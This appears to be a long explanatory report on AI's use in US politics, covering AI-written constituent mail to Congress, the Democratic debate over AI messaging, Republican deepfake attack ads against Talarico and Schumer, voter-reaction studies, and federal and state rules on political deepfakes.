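A reply doesn't prove that an office believed a person wrote the letter, because an office that answers all its mail would also reply to AI-written letters. But some legislators clearly did believe the letters. Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* mentions personal responses to letters written by GPT-3. One of the GPT-3 letters was written as if by a 15-year-old girl with a pregnant friend.

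The experiment is weak evidence of how often AI-written letters would fool congressional offices today. Those offices have more staff than most state legislators and usually ask for an address, but GPT-3 made mistakes that current models seldom make. One letter introduced its author as "Rebecca Johnson" and a "single father", which made at least one legislator suspicious.

### How much AI-written mail reaches Congress

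Recent evidence shows that advocates use AI to contact Congress, but not how much. Ward testified that advocacy campaigns and cybercriminals were already using it to "engage and target Congress". In May 2026 Keeping Pace, POPVOX Foundation's newsletter for congressional staff, reported that lobbyists and advocacy groups were using AI agents, programs that can carry out a series of tasks on their own, for constituent outreach and for tracking bills. Neither chamber had approved agents for its own staff, so offices still needed a person to start each reply, while advocacy groups could automate the messages they sent.

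Federal agencies have a similar problem with public comments on proposed rules. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that energy projects and environmental rules had drawn large numbers of comments, "often generated with the help of automation tools and artificial intelligence". Some agencies were considering systems to screen them. The same groups probably also send AI-written mail to Congress, but comments to agencies don't show that they do.

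Outsiders can't measure the share of constituent mail written with AI the way they did for floor speeches, because the letters aren't public. An office could run its own mail through an AI detector, but pasting letters into one might break the rule on constituent data. Even a perfect detector would not separate fake constituents from real ones who used AI. A constituent who speaks little English and asks ChatGPT to tidy up a letter about her rent has as much right to an answer as anyone else.

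A safer check would be to phone 100 people picked at random from a suspicious campaign. If 30 said they had never written, the office would know something was badly wrong without giving a chatbot any data.

### What a letter is worth

Kreps and Kriner argue that easily produced text weakens mail as a sign of public opinion. Letters used to take effort, so a large number of them showed that people cared about an issue. One campaigner with a chatbot can now produce 100 different letters in minutes, and the office can't tell them from letters that 100 constituents each spent half an hour writing.

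The usual reply to concerns about AI-written mail is that form letters had already ruined mail as a measure of constituent opinion. Advocacy groups have long let supporters send a ready-made message with a click, and congressional staff once joked about measuring mail "by the word and by the pound", according to *Bots in Congress* (Schuman, Harris and Graves, 2023). Mail was also never a representative sample of opinion. In a survey by Ohio State University's Institute for Democratic Engagement and Accountability (2025), only 21.7% of respondents had contacted a member of Congress in the past year.

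Congressional staff could recognize form letters and discount them. Modern Action tells its users that 92% of staff say individualized messages influence undecided lawmakers, compared with 56% for form letters. AI can make a form letter look individualized, so staff may stop trusting individualized messages. In 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on internet rules, only 6% of the 21.7 million it received were unique. The repetition exposed the fake campaigns, but a chatbot would have made every comment different.

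Letters from verified constituents would still show how many people were willing to put their names to a position, as a petition does, but would no longer show how strongly they felt. Offices that want to know what the district thinks would do better to pay for a poll, as Kreps and Kriner suggest, or hold more town meetings. Schuman and colleagues hoped that a flood of AI mail might push Congress back toward "getting real people in a room together".

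Mail also gives offices facts, which are useful however long the letter took to write. If a trucker writes that a new rule forces him to park 40 miles from his route, the office can check that claim even if a chatbot drafted the letter. A chatbot can also make up such a story, so the office would have to call the trucker before using it. Noveck said at the hearing that asking people how a provision would affect their community produces information a committee can use, while asking what they think produces opinions.

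### Faster replies and the missing reader

Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, told NOTUS that he could see AI helping to improve constituent services on Capitol Hill. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* reports that AI raised constituents' trust in two experiments by Kreps and Maurice Jakesch by making communication more personal and responsive.

Yet Michael Neblo of Ohio State told the hearing that in a survey of 1,000 citizens, 80% said AI chatbots were not acceptable for matters of substance. The two findings can both be true, because people may well prefer a prompt and specific letter to a vague one that arrives two months later, and still object if they learn that no one read what they wrote. Torres said her constituents "want to feel that there is a human on the other side". Representative Joseph Morelle of New York, the senior Democrat on the full committee, complained that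 customer service chatbots just repeated the frequently asked questions.

Amber Hulse, a Republican state senator in South Dakota, told the Post's reporters that she uses AI for constituent email and almost everything else. Lawmakers there have no full-time staff, so without AI some of her constituents might get no answer at all. Members of Congress have staff to read their mail, so they would give up more by leaving it to AI.

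Someone who reads the mail can notice things that a count of tags leaves out, such as an argument nobody in the office had considered or a plea for help at the end of a letter about daylight saving time. AI might catch some of these if someone told it to look for them. But if an advocacy group's agent writes the letter and a chatbot summarizes and answers it, the member learns nothing from the exchange. Noveck listed "AI-talking-to-AI" among the risks, though she considered it manageable.

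In *Arguing with the Machine*, McCabe, himself a legislator, argues that AI-written mail poses a particular danger to conscientious legislators, because answering every argument point by point would take time from constituents who write in their own voice. Having a chatbot answer the mail would save that time, but it would also reward campaigns for sending more.

Neblo thought AI could transform the handling of routine requests, but warned that it would not "dent the core problem" unless offices used the freed time well. Casework seems the best use of that time. Torres said her office had recovered more than $23 million for constituents by August 2025, and that some of its cases had been open for ten years. If a chatbot saves a legislative correspondent ten hours a week on form letters, the office could spend those hours calling agencies about such cases. Kim seems to have this kind of service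 in mind.

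## The Democratic argument over AI-generated messaging

Andy Kim was thinking of constituent services, but other Democrats whom NOTUS interviewed wanted the party to use AI in its political messaging. Cory Booker, who leads Senate Democrats' online outreach, said that leaving it out of "a larger communication strategy would be malpractice" and that he would keep pushing his colleagues to use it. Bobic and Larreal published the interviews on April 23, 2026, more than six months before the midterm elections.

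Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona worried that Democrats would fall behind. He told NOTUS that he had downloaded Claude partly because Republicans were relying on AI and he wanted to understand what it could do. He said Democrats had already been slow to take up social media and podcasts in earlier campaigns. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, who chairs the Democratic Senatorial Campaign Committee, thought AI could make "some pretty good, funny ads" but left the choice to candidates.

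The Democratic National Committee (DNC), the party's national organization, had meanwhile barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). A new DNC policy did let them use Google's Gemini for coding, data analysis and other tasks. A DNC official said that Gemini worked well with the committee's existing tools and that staff had used AI more under the policy. The ban applied only to the committee's own staff, so it did not stop a senator from using Claude or a candidate from making an AI video.

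### Which uses each Democrat supports

Democrats who talk about "using AI" in their messaging often don't say which uses they mean. A press secretary can ask a chatbot to shorten a statement or predict the other side's reply, then write the final text herself. She can also have it write the whole statement in her boss's voice. Other AI tools make images, audio and video, from harmless cartoons to deepfakes.

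| Democrat | Editing and planning | Writing in a member's voice | AI-made images or video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cory Booker | Supports it | No clear position | No clear position, but wants the party to experiment |
| Mark Kelly | Uses Claude to learn what it can do | No clear position | No clear position |
| Kirsten Gillibrand | Up to candidates | Up to candidates | Up to candidates, and thinks funny ads can work |
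| Chris Murphy | Uses Claude to find words and phrases | No clear position | No clear position |
| Jake Auchincloss | Uses a chatbot to track his positions | Does not use it to write his speeches | No clear position |
| Elissa Slotkin | Allows it | Bars AI-written speeches and public remarks | No clear position |

Booker said he wanted colleagues to use AI "constructively" to convey their policies. That sounds more like using AI to help explain a bill than to make fake videos of Republicans, but it could cover almost anything. He coaches senators on communication, much of which is official work, whereas Gillibrand was talking about campaigns. Few studies of how voters react to AI deal with official messages.

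News coverage may make the argument harder to follow. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) analyzed 3,333 articles about AI in US elections and found that about 64% discussed deception, while only 9% discussed how AI could help run a campaign or reach voters. A reader used to this coverage could easily take Booker's comments as a call for deepfakes.

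### Writing in a member's voice

A chatbot like the "JDA bot", which tracks Auchincloss's positions from his public writing, usually runs a search before it answers. If an aide asks what Auchincloss has said about tariffs, software finds the most relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, and the model uses them to answer. The aide can then check the answer against the original speech.

The aide could also use the same archive to generate a new speech by asking the JDA bot for a statement on tariffs in the style of those passages. The bot is a research tool mainly because the office has decided not to use it to write speeches.

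Auchincloss's 2023 ChatGPT speech relied on a much cruder method. The Franklin Observer's *Cong. Auchincloss Pivots from Robots in Franklin to AI in DC* printed the prompt, which began "You are Jake Auchincloss, a Member of Congress" and asked for a formal speech. The prompt included links to the bill and a press release, which ChatGPT could not open at the time, and no samples of his writing. The model was well equipped to imitate a typical member of Congress but had little to help it sound like Auchincloss.

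Chatbots imitate a person's writing much better when given samples, which is why one Democratic office was looking into giving a chatbot its member's past statements. But staff wrote many of those statements, so the chatbot may learn the style of a speechwriter who left years ago. If the office keeps adding AI-written statements to the samples, the chatbot will also increasingly imitate its own writing.

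A more serious problem is that a draft in a member's usual style can contain a position the member has never taken, and staff may miss it. Suppose a representative has often spoken about farming but never about a proposed tariff on fertilizer. A chatbot given her old speeches could write a convincing statement against the tariff, and an aide might not notice that she hadn't decided. The aide can check a summary of her past positions against the record, but would have to ask her whether she holds a new one.

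Representative Jamie Raskin of Maryland, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, told the Post that "we want to make sure we're using AI, and AI isn't using us," The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Members could reasonably follow that advice by settling their position before anyone asks AI for a draft in their voice.

Campaigns seem to be moving faster than congressional offices. Kelly Dietrich, founder of the National Democratic Training Committee, which trains Democratic candidates, told the Post's Matt Shuham that AI tools can now continually update themselves to match a candidate's voice (*AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*, 2026). The committee's 2025 course compared AI to a capable intern, but a year later Dietrich compared it to "a really good deputy".

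### Whether Republicans gain from AI ads

Booker's and Kelly's comments imply that Republicans gain from AI-made content, that Democrats are behind, and that a party that holds back will lose votes, though neither senator made this argument formally.

Republicans spent more on AI ads than Democrats. The Wesleyan Media Project, which studies political advertising, estimated that campaigns spent over $137 million on AI-generated or AI-enhanced ads in the 2026 midterms, up from $50,000 in 2024, Shuham reported. Republican candidates and groups accounted for 88% of that spending.

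These figures are rough. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) says researchers found the ads through news reports, AI disclaimers and their own viewing. By early September they had found 164 ads, 69% of them without a disclaimer. This method works best for ads that look artificial or cause controversy, so it would probably miss a Democratic ad that used AI only to clean up the background. Missed ads are still unlikely to explain such a large gap between the parties.

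The spending shows that Republican strategists thought the ads were worth buying, but it doesn't show that the ads won votes. In March, political strategists and experts told Reuters (2026) that the ads appeared to be effective. After the election, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reported that Republican strategists were still learning how to use AI in ads after "bruising" losses. Democrat James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won his Senate race in Texas.

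The election result is also weak evidence, because voters had many reasons to choose Democrats, and Republicans might have lost by more without the ads. But Republicans' spending doesn't show that AI gained them votes either. Some Republican operatives told Axios that voters might dismiss the ads as "AI slop" or decide that the people behind them were dishonest.

The clearest benefit of AI-generated messaging is its lower cost. *As Republicans embrace AI in campaigning, Democrats bet on a backlash* (Weigel, 2026) quotes Joanna Rodriguez, the communications director of the National Republican Senatorial Committee, as saying AI could save an operative "thousands of dollars and hours, if not days, of work". Rodriguez has an obvious interest in praising the committee's methods, but her claim is plausible because an AI video needs no actors or film crew, though the money spent on an ad is still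 wasted if it persuades nobody.

### How far behind Democrats are

In March 2026, the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) surveyed 213 of its members. The AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026) reports that 49% of Democratic consultants used AI for work every day, compared with 64% of Republicans. A year earlier, the figures were 28% and 44%.

The 2026 survey included only about 96 consultants from each party, so the 15-point gap in daily use is barely larger than chance could explain. But the gap was almost the same in 2025, which makes it more believable. Daily use rose by about 20 points a year in both parties, so Democratic consultants were roughly nine months behind Republicans. The gap in AI ads is much larger. Democratic consultants were also more likely than Republicans to use ChatGPT and Claude, the two chatbots the DNC had barred.

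Democrats' caution about AI ads seems to stem only partly from ethical concerns. According to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 56% of Democratic consultants thought it would be ethical to make an ad entirely with AI and disclose this, compared with 68% of Republicans. Without disclosure, the figures fell to 11% and 20%. Many Democratic consultants would apparently accept a labeled AI ad, though their party aired few.

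Republicans also use AI for planning in ways that Democrats have been slower to adopt. Axios reported that some use a platform called Aaru, which creates simulated voters and polls them on candidates or events. Republicans who had tried it told Axios that it modeled an area's voters well, though their satisfaction doesn't show that it is accurate. When Authentic, a Democratic fundraising firm, tested fundraising emails on AI-created donors, the responses relied on stereotypes about "coastal folks and people of color". The firm dropped the tool, so Democrats may not have lost much by being slower to adopt this use of AI.

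Booker has worried about this sort of lag since before the AI push. Days before the 2024 election, he told Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, that Democrats were "way behind" on social media, according to NOTUS's *Inside the Democratic Battle to Go Viral*. In March 2025, he aimed to double online engagement with Democratic senators' content within a year. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that, by his office's count, their posts responding to Trump's address to Congress had drawn more than 87 million views.

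Semafor's *How Cory Booker convinced his party to get extremely online* attributes much of the change in senators' accounts to people talking directly to the camera, with fewer press releases and canned quotes. These habits do not require AI, and a senator who is bad at social media may gain more from copying them than from having a chatbot produce more posts.

Democrats already feared falling behind the GOP on AI in May 2024, when Joe Biden was still running for reelection. ABC News carried an Associated Press story about this fear that month, *Nervous about falling behind the GOP, Democrats are wrestling*.

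### How voters react

Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) reports a May poll of 1,000 adults about campaigns that use AI to write websites, advertising materials and canvassing scripts. 44.7% said they would be less likely to support the candidate, 11.0% said they would be more likely, and 44.3% said it would make no difference. Nearly three-quarters wanted campaigns always to disclose when AI had helped write a message.

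But people are bad at predicting what will change their vote, and experiments suggest that the actual penalty may be much smaller. Jungherr and colleagues ran three studies with more than 7,600 Americans. The last study, of 4,451 people, tested whether a party became less popular after people learned it had used AI to deceive voters. People strongly disapproved of the deception, but the party's favorability did not fall significantly among its supporters, its opponents or independents.

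Deceptive AI use made people more likely to support strict AI regulation, including a general ban on AI development. The party that ran the ad seems to escape most of the blame, probably because opponents already disliked it and supporters found excuses for it. This is evidence against the view of Democrats who expect voters to punish Republicans for fake videos, but it doesn't show that such videos win votes.

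Labels may do more harm. The AAPC's foundation made two versions of an ad for a fictional mayoral candidate, one without AI and one with an AI-generated voice and facial expressions. Each viewer saw one version, with or without a notice that the ad had been "manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence", and recorded their reactions moment by moment.

Approval fell sharply when a campaign ad carried an AI disclaimer, even if the ad contained no AI, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. Viewers also paid closer attention. A disclaimer in large type lowered trust, while many viewers missed one in small type. People more familiar with technology reacted less.

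The AAPC has an interest in this result because consultants would rather not label their ads. But New York University researchers had found much the same in 2024, when they tested ads from fictional candidates on 1,000 people. Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads* reports that an AI disclaimer made the candidate seem less trustworthy and less appealing.

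Both experiments used unknown candidates, so viewers had little else to judge them by. A label would probably hurt a newcomer in a primary more than a well-known senator, because most voters have already made up their minds about the senator. The label's wording may also matter, because "manipulated" suggests fakery. Four kinds of AI label did no measurable harm in tests of commercial video ads, according to TV Technology's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance*.

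People's opinions also depend on what AI does in the ad. Gallup asked adults about businesses that disclose their use of AI. It found that 75% accepted AI for brainstorming or early drafts of ads and 53% accepted it for the final text, images or video, but 62% found AI-created people or voices unacceptable. Voters may hold politicians to a stricter standard than businesses. If they make the same distinctions, though, Murphy's use of Claude as a thesaurus carries little risk, while a synthetic narrator would be much riskier.

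Across three experiments with 4,829 people, *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found that reading a message written by a language model changed people's attitudes significantly. Higher Ground Labs, a funder of political technology that works with Democratic campaigns, ran a larger test, described in *AI and Political Ad Content*. Agencies made political content with different amounts of AI, and the researchers tested it on 37,867 adults in 11 battleground states.

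Campaigns & Elections' *Fear Not Humans, AI Is Not Here for Your Campaign Job* reports that AI-generated content with a final human review was the most persuasive. But the AAPC's summary of the study was more cautious, saying that teams with enough expertise made AI ads as persuasive as human ones. The AAPC's version is a safer basis for campaigns' decisions, and it still gives them a reason to use AI if the work is quicker. An executive whose company's platform hosted the content said that one way of using AI had taken two hours of work.

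These studies support using AI to write and test drafts, which saves time without an obvious loss of quality. They give Democrats little reason to think they lost votes by avoiding AI-made people and voices. More imaginative uses, such as an obvious cartoon, might still work, but few experiments have tested them. Gillibrand had something closer to this in mind.

### Jobs, data centers and authenticity

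Many Democrats object to AI in campaigns for reasons other than its effectiveness. Weigel describes "dread" in Democratic firms about what widespread AI use would do to visual artists and camera crews. Leah Bae of Higher Ground Labs was more reassuring and said human expertise "remains paramount" because people still had to review the content. But a campaign that can replace several days of filming and editing with two hours of work will need fewer people, even if it keeps a human reviewer.

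The job losses would also make it awkward for Democrats to campaign on workers' fears of AI. Karthik Ganapathy, a co-founder of Tomorrow Together, a Democratic political action committee that wants guardrails on AI, told Shuham that many Americans see themselves as "on the losing side" of the technology. A candidate who promises to protect those people in an ad made with AI instead of a film crew would be easy to accuse of hypocrisy.

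Data centers raise a similar problem. Mikie Sherrill in New Jersey and Abigail Spanberger in Virginia both won governor's races in 2025 after campaigning against data centers, according to Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026). Booker and Kelly could themselves be accused of hypocrisy. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported that Kelly's spokesperson said there should be "no data centers in communities that don't want them," and that Booker's team pointed to a bill he supports that would put requirements on data centers.

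The usual answer is that people can use a technology and still want rules for it. Murphy does both, and shortening a press release with Claude uses very little electricity. This answer is convincing for a senator who wants data centers to be run better, but less convincing for one who wants to stop their construction, because making AI video at the scale of a national campaign adds to the demand for data centers.

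The objection about authenticity is harder to answer, because politicians want voters to believe they mean what they say. In March 2025, more than two dozen Senate Democrats posted videos with identical scripts criticizing Trump's speech, and Republicans mocked them for it. They were embarrassed by an ordinary script, but offices that let chatbots write their posts run the same risk if they use the same chatbot with similar prompts.

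Valentina Perez of GMMB, a Democratic ad firm, said the firm advises clients to consider whether obvious AI use would undercut an ad's message. This is more useful than a general ban because the effect depends on the ad. Viewers' suspicion that AI was used would badly weaken a candidate's account of her mother's illness but would do little harm to a cartoon of a billionaire sitting on a pile of money.

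Some Democrats think the party is too cautious about AI. Julian Mulvey, whose firm makes content for Zohran Mamdani and Graham Platner, told Weigel that Democrats should use AI in ads because it offers too many opportunities for visual storytelling to ignore. He approved of California's rules against making opponents appear to say things they didn't. California Governor Gavin Newsom has used AI images more than any other Democrat, mostly to parody Trump's own AI posts. The parody works partly because everyone can see that the images are fake, so it is a poor model for a senator explaining a health care bill.

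### What Democrats did in the midterms

Democrats mostly kept AI-made images and video out of their ads. In the September count, pro-Democratic sponsors accounted for 11% of the ads (about 18) and 14% of the spending (about $11 million). Jasmine Crockett of Texas used AI to make a crowd look bigger in one ad and posted an AI video of herself, Trump and others as babies, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026). Hardly anyone would mistake the baby video for real, but the enlarged crowd could mislead viewers, which weakened the party's claim to be the honest one.

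A Texas House primary between two Democrats also featured AI images. A group supporting Colin Allred used them to show Representative Julie Johnson with Trump and Kristi Noem, and Allred's campaign distanced itself from them. Johnson told Weigel she didn't have "a huge problem" with AI-generated ads that used her face, but objected to images of a scene that had never happened. Her distinction is sensible because it depends on whether the picture is false, regardless of what software made it.

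Other Democrats made a selling point of avoiding AI in their ads, while the party's staff used it for other work. Talarico's ad about data centers carried the line "Made by humans, not AI". In another, he said he didn't need AI because the truth about his opponent was bad enough. In late October, Democrats also bought $4 million of ads in four swing House districts to test voters' anxiety about AI (Curi, 2026, *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*).

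Much of that work was routine. Authentic, the fundraising firm, used AI to draft emails as soon as news broke. Around 200 campaigns, from school boards to Congress, used CampSight, a tool that tracks the answers voters get from chatbots about candidates and suggests how to improve them. For example, it might suggest that a campaign publish its full policy proposals on its website, where a chatbot can find them.

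CampSight can also affect what candidates say. Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a progressive group whose advocacy arm operates the tool, told Shuham that chatbots' answers were influencing how candidates thought about their positions as well as how they wrote about them. Haines pointed out that candidates have always adjusted to press coverage. But a chatbot's answer is a poor reason to change a policy, because the answer may be different after the chatbot's next update, whereas a reporter can explain why a proposal seems vague.

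Party policy did not settle the argument. In 2024 the DNC asked several Democratic campaign committees to sign guidelines for using AI responsibly, but AP's *Democrats wanted an agreement on using artificial intelligence. It went nowhere* (2024) reports that no agreement resulted. The 2026 policy on Gemini covered only the DNC's own staff. More than 1,000 people took a course in which Dietrich's group advised candidates against fake videos of opponents, but the group could not enforce this advice. Candidates still decided for themselves, as Gillibrand had said in April, and most chose not to use AI ads.

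## The Republican AI video of James Talarico and the rules on deepfakes

On March 11, 2026, the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the party's campaign committee for Senate races, released a video in which an AI-generated James Talarico reads out the real Talarico's old social media posts. Talarico, then a Texas state representative, had won the Democratic nomination for the US Senate the week before, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico’s words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026).

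### Real posts and invented comments

In the 85-second video, Talarico's likeness, in a blazer and open-collared shirt, looks into the camera and reads excerpts from posts he wrote in 2021 about race, religion and transgender people, and from a 2013 post about a Planned Parenthood march he had joined as a teenager. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, called the video "hyper-realistic", according to Dale's *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate*. Farid noticed, however, that the sound and picture were slightly out of sync. The Bulwark's *How to Counter the GOP’s AI Psyops* describes the posts appearing in front of the likeness's mouth, which probably made the mismatch harder to see.

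Between posts, the likeness comments on them. In the NRSC's transcript, it says "So true, so true" after the first post and "Oh this one is touching" before another. Dale found no evidence that Talarico ever made these comments, which account for about 30 of the roughly 170 words the likeness speaks.

The words "AI GENERATED" appear in the bottom right corner for almost the whole ad. They are larger for about three seconds near the start and for the last five seconds, but smaller and fainter for more than a minute in between. A narrator also calls the video a "dramatic reading" at the beginning and end. Farid, whose job is to spot fakes, told Dale that he missed the label on first viewing.

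The NRSC's press release represented Talarico's words less accurately than the video did. It accused him of calling white men the greatest domestic terrorist threat to the country, but his post said "Radicalized white men". The video includes the word "radicalized", but a second voice then repeats only "White men". A spokesperson also accused Talarico of advocating open borders, although nothing in the transcript mentions the border or immigration.

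### Chuck Schumer and "Deepfake Raja"

The NRSC had made a similar video five months earlier, on the 17th day of the 2025 government shutdown. In that 30-second ad, an AI version of Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, twice says, "Every day gets better for us." Schumer had said this in a print interview with Punchbowl News, so no footage existed. An Associated Press story in Newsday (2025) reported that he was suggesting a longer shutdown would help Democrats politically. The ad mixes the AI footage with real video of military families waiting at a food bank, and ends with a close-up of the AI Schumer grinning. NOTUS described the ad's AI label as a small watermark in the bottom right corner.

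The NRSC used Schumer's real words but invented his expression. A reader of the interview could reasonably think he was being callous or that he was coolly assessing the politics. The NRSC gave him a grin that makes him seem callous, with no evidence of how he looked when he spoke.

Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, used a deepfake of himself to show that bad actors could impersonate senior officials. At a March 2025 hearing on Chinese cyber threats, he had "Deepfake Raja" ask a question on his behalf. He believed it was the first time anyone had asked a question that way at a congressional hearing, according to his July 2025 letter to Secretary of State Marco Rubio, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025). He wrote the letter after someone posing as Rubio had tried to reach at least three foreign ministers, a senator and a governor.

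| Video | Consent | Words | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnamoorthi, March 2025 | Yes, he used his own likeness | His own question | He presented it as a demonstration |
| Schumer, October 2025 | No | A real quotation from a print interview | Small watermark |
| Talarico, March 2026 | No | Real posts and about 30 invented words | Small label, faint for most of the video |

An ad can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) reported that Republican Stacy Garrity's campaign for governor of Pennsylvania had an AI version of Governor Josh Shapiro announce that the ad "was created with AI, thanks to big, beautiful data centers". Viewers could hardly miss that disclosure, but the campaign made up Shapiro's words. Jennifer Wexton, by contrast, consented to the cloning of her voice and used it to speak her own words,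 so a label would have added little.

### Whether a true quotation can mislead

The NRSC defends both videos by saying that the words are real. "These are Chuck Schumer's own words," its communications director, Joanna Rodriguez, told the Associated Press, adding that video let voters see and hear them. A person familiar with the committee's thinking made a similar argument to Dale about the Talarico video. The person called AI a "consistently effective" way to draw attention to opponents' statements, but had no comment on the remarks the NRSC had added.

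This defense has some merit, because voters have good reason to want to know what a Senate candidate has written, and many would scroll past a screenshot of an old post. Talarico's campaign accused Republicans of misleading Texans, but its statements to Dale and the Washington Examiner did not dispute that he wrote the posts.

However, the NRSC could have hired a narrator to read the posts. Unlike a narrator, a likeness of Talarico makes it appear that he is still proud of the posts and would happily read them to a camera. He did once write "in my faith, God is non-binary", but he did not record himself in 2026 admiring that line, as a viewer might conclude. Farid made a similar point to Dale, saying that seeing the candidate read the posts "lands differently" and could reasonably count as deceptive.

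Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, went further in *Talarico Deepfake Proves Urgent Need for Federal AI Protections*, arguing that voters have "no realistic way" to tell such a video from a real one and calling the watermark almost an admission of wrongdoing. His first claim doesn't hold for all deepfakes, because some are obviously fake. In January 2026 Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, who was also running for the Senate, posted a deepfake of his Republican rival John Cornyn dancing with Representative Jasmine Crockett. The Texas Tribune (2026) quotes Paxton's explanation that Cornyn had called Crockett his "dance partner". The video presented a figure of speech as a real event, but it probably deceived fewer people than the Talarico video did, because hardly anyone would believe that the two senior politicians had danced together on camera.

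The NRSC's defense therefore applies to the posts but not to the performance, and certainly not to the 30 extra words. The committee could have answered most of the criticism by leaving out the comments, showing each post's date and making the label as large as the posts' text. It had a reason not to enlarge the label, though, because experiments suggest that AI disclaimers lower viewers' trust in an ad.

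Voters seem to object most to made-up statements. In a survey of 1,568 likely voters by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, about nine in ten said it was "completely unacceptable" to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said, with or without a label, Shuham reported. The Talarico video's added comments fit that description, but people might judge the posts more leniently because he did write them. The consultants' association declared deepfakes contrary to its code of ethics in 2023, according to The Washington Times (2023). Deepfakes evidently still appeared in the midterms.

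### House rules and federal election law

A House office would not have been allowed to make the Talarico video as part of its official work. The House *Communications Standards Manual* (2024) limits official communications to official congressional business, which excludes campaign ads. The House's AI guidance also forbids staff from using chatbots to make deepfakes.

An older memo, the House Committee on Ethics' *Intentional Use of Audio-Visual Distortions & Deep Fakes* (January 2020), applies more broadly to members' conduct, including campaign organizations they control. It reminded members and staff to take care with what they post. Lawfare explains that sharing deepfakes "intended to mislead the public" could violate the House's Code of Official Conduct. Krishnamoorthi's deepfake should pass that test easily, since he made it to warn people about deception. A House member whose campaign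 posted something like the Talarico video would have more trouble passing it, and the outcome might depend on whether the Ethics Committee thought the faint label showed an honest intention. The memo does not bind the NRSC, the campaign arm of Senate Republicans, or the outside groups that made many of the year's other deepfakes.

Those groups are subject to federal election law, which has no provision written for AI ads. The Federal Election Campaign Act does ban two kinds of fraudulent misrepresentation, according to the FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024). Candidates and their agents may not pretend to speak for another candidate or party in a way that damages that candidate or party, and nobody may raise money by falsely claiming to act for a candidate or party.

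In July 2023 Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces the act, for a rule stating that the law covers deliberately deceptive AI content. The FEC received more than 2,000 comments on the petition. In September 2024 the commissioners voted 3 to 1, with two abstentions, against writing a new rule, according to Torchinsky and Roberts in *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*. They then voted 5 to 1 to issue an interpretive rule, which explains how the agency reads the existing law. This rule treats the ban as "technology neutral", so a deepfake can break the law just as a forged signature can. The FEC (2024) stated that the interpretive rule "does not bind the Commission", which decides each case separately.

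Even on that reading, the law is hard to apply to the Talarico video. The first ban covers only candidates and their agents, and the NRSC is a party committee. Republicans had not yet chosen Talarico's opponent when the video came out, although the NRSC was backing Cornyn. Anyone bringing a complaint would have to show that the NRSC was acting for a candidate, and that it was pretending to speak for Talarico in a video that carried its own logo. The second ban would apply only if the NRSC had used the video to ask for money in his name.

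A later ad from Paxton's campaign came closer to breaking the first ban. Paxton, by then the Republican nominee, used an AI-generated Talarico who scrawls on a Bible with a crayon and reads, "In the beginning God was non-binary, and he wasn't a Christian." This time a candidate's campaign was responsible, and it had invented the words. But few people would mistake the ad for a message from Talarico's campaign, so the FEC might still decide that Paxton had not pretended to speak for him.

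The FEC could not have ruled on either ad before the election. It lost its quorum in the spring of 2025 and has since had only two commissioners, when it needs four to hold meetings, issue advisory opinions or approve enforcement. Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, reported on December 7 that more than 300 enforcement matters were waiting, roughly a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. The Senate was due to vote that evening on two Republican nominees who would restore the quorum. Even with a quorum, a complaint about a 2026 deepfake could wait a long time behind that backlog, and the commissioners often split along party lines.

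### State laws, courts and platforms

States have done more. Solender reported that by October 2026, four had banned certain deepfakes in political ads and 27 others required some form of disclosure. The laws vary so much that the same video can be a crime in one state and need no label in another.

Texas has one of the strictest laws. Since 2019 it has been a misdemeanor there, with up to a year in jail, to make a deepfake and have it published within 30 days of an election. The maker must have intended both to deceive and to hurt a candidate or influence the result. The NRSC released its video almost eight months before the November election, too early for the law to apply. According to Common Dreams, the law also covers only state races, so it would not apply to a US Senate race at any time. Lawmakers proposed dropping the 30-day limit and requiring disclosure in paid ads, but the bills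 failed despite some support from both parties. Talarico, who was in the legislature, told NBC that he had tried to ban deepfakes in political campaigns.

The 30-day limit makes some sense for a false claim that appears too close to a vote for an opponent to answer, but less for an ad that people can keep sharing for months. A voter who saw the AI video of Talarico in March and never saw a correction would go to the polls with the same false impression as someone who saw it in October.

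Georgia's law does not require disclosure in political ads. The Senate Leadership Fund, a political action committee aligned with Senate Republicans, ran deepfakes there that showed Democratic Senator Jon Ossoff getting beauty treatments, and it did not say that it had used AI. In Michigan, a group called Front Line Action made an ad showing the Democratic candidate Abdul El-Sayed playing a board game with a "Death to America" card. The scene was as false as the NRSC's, but the disclosure was much clearer. The ad stated both in writing and aloud that AI had created some or all of it.

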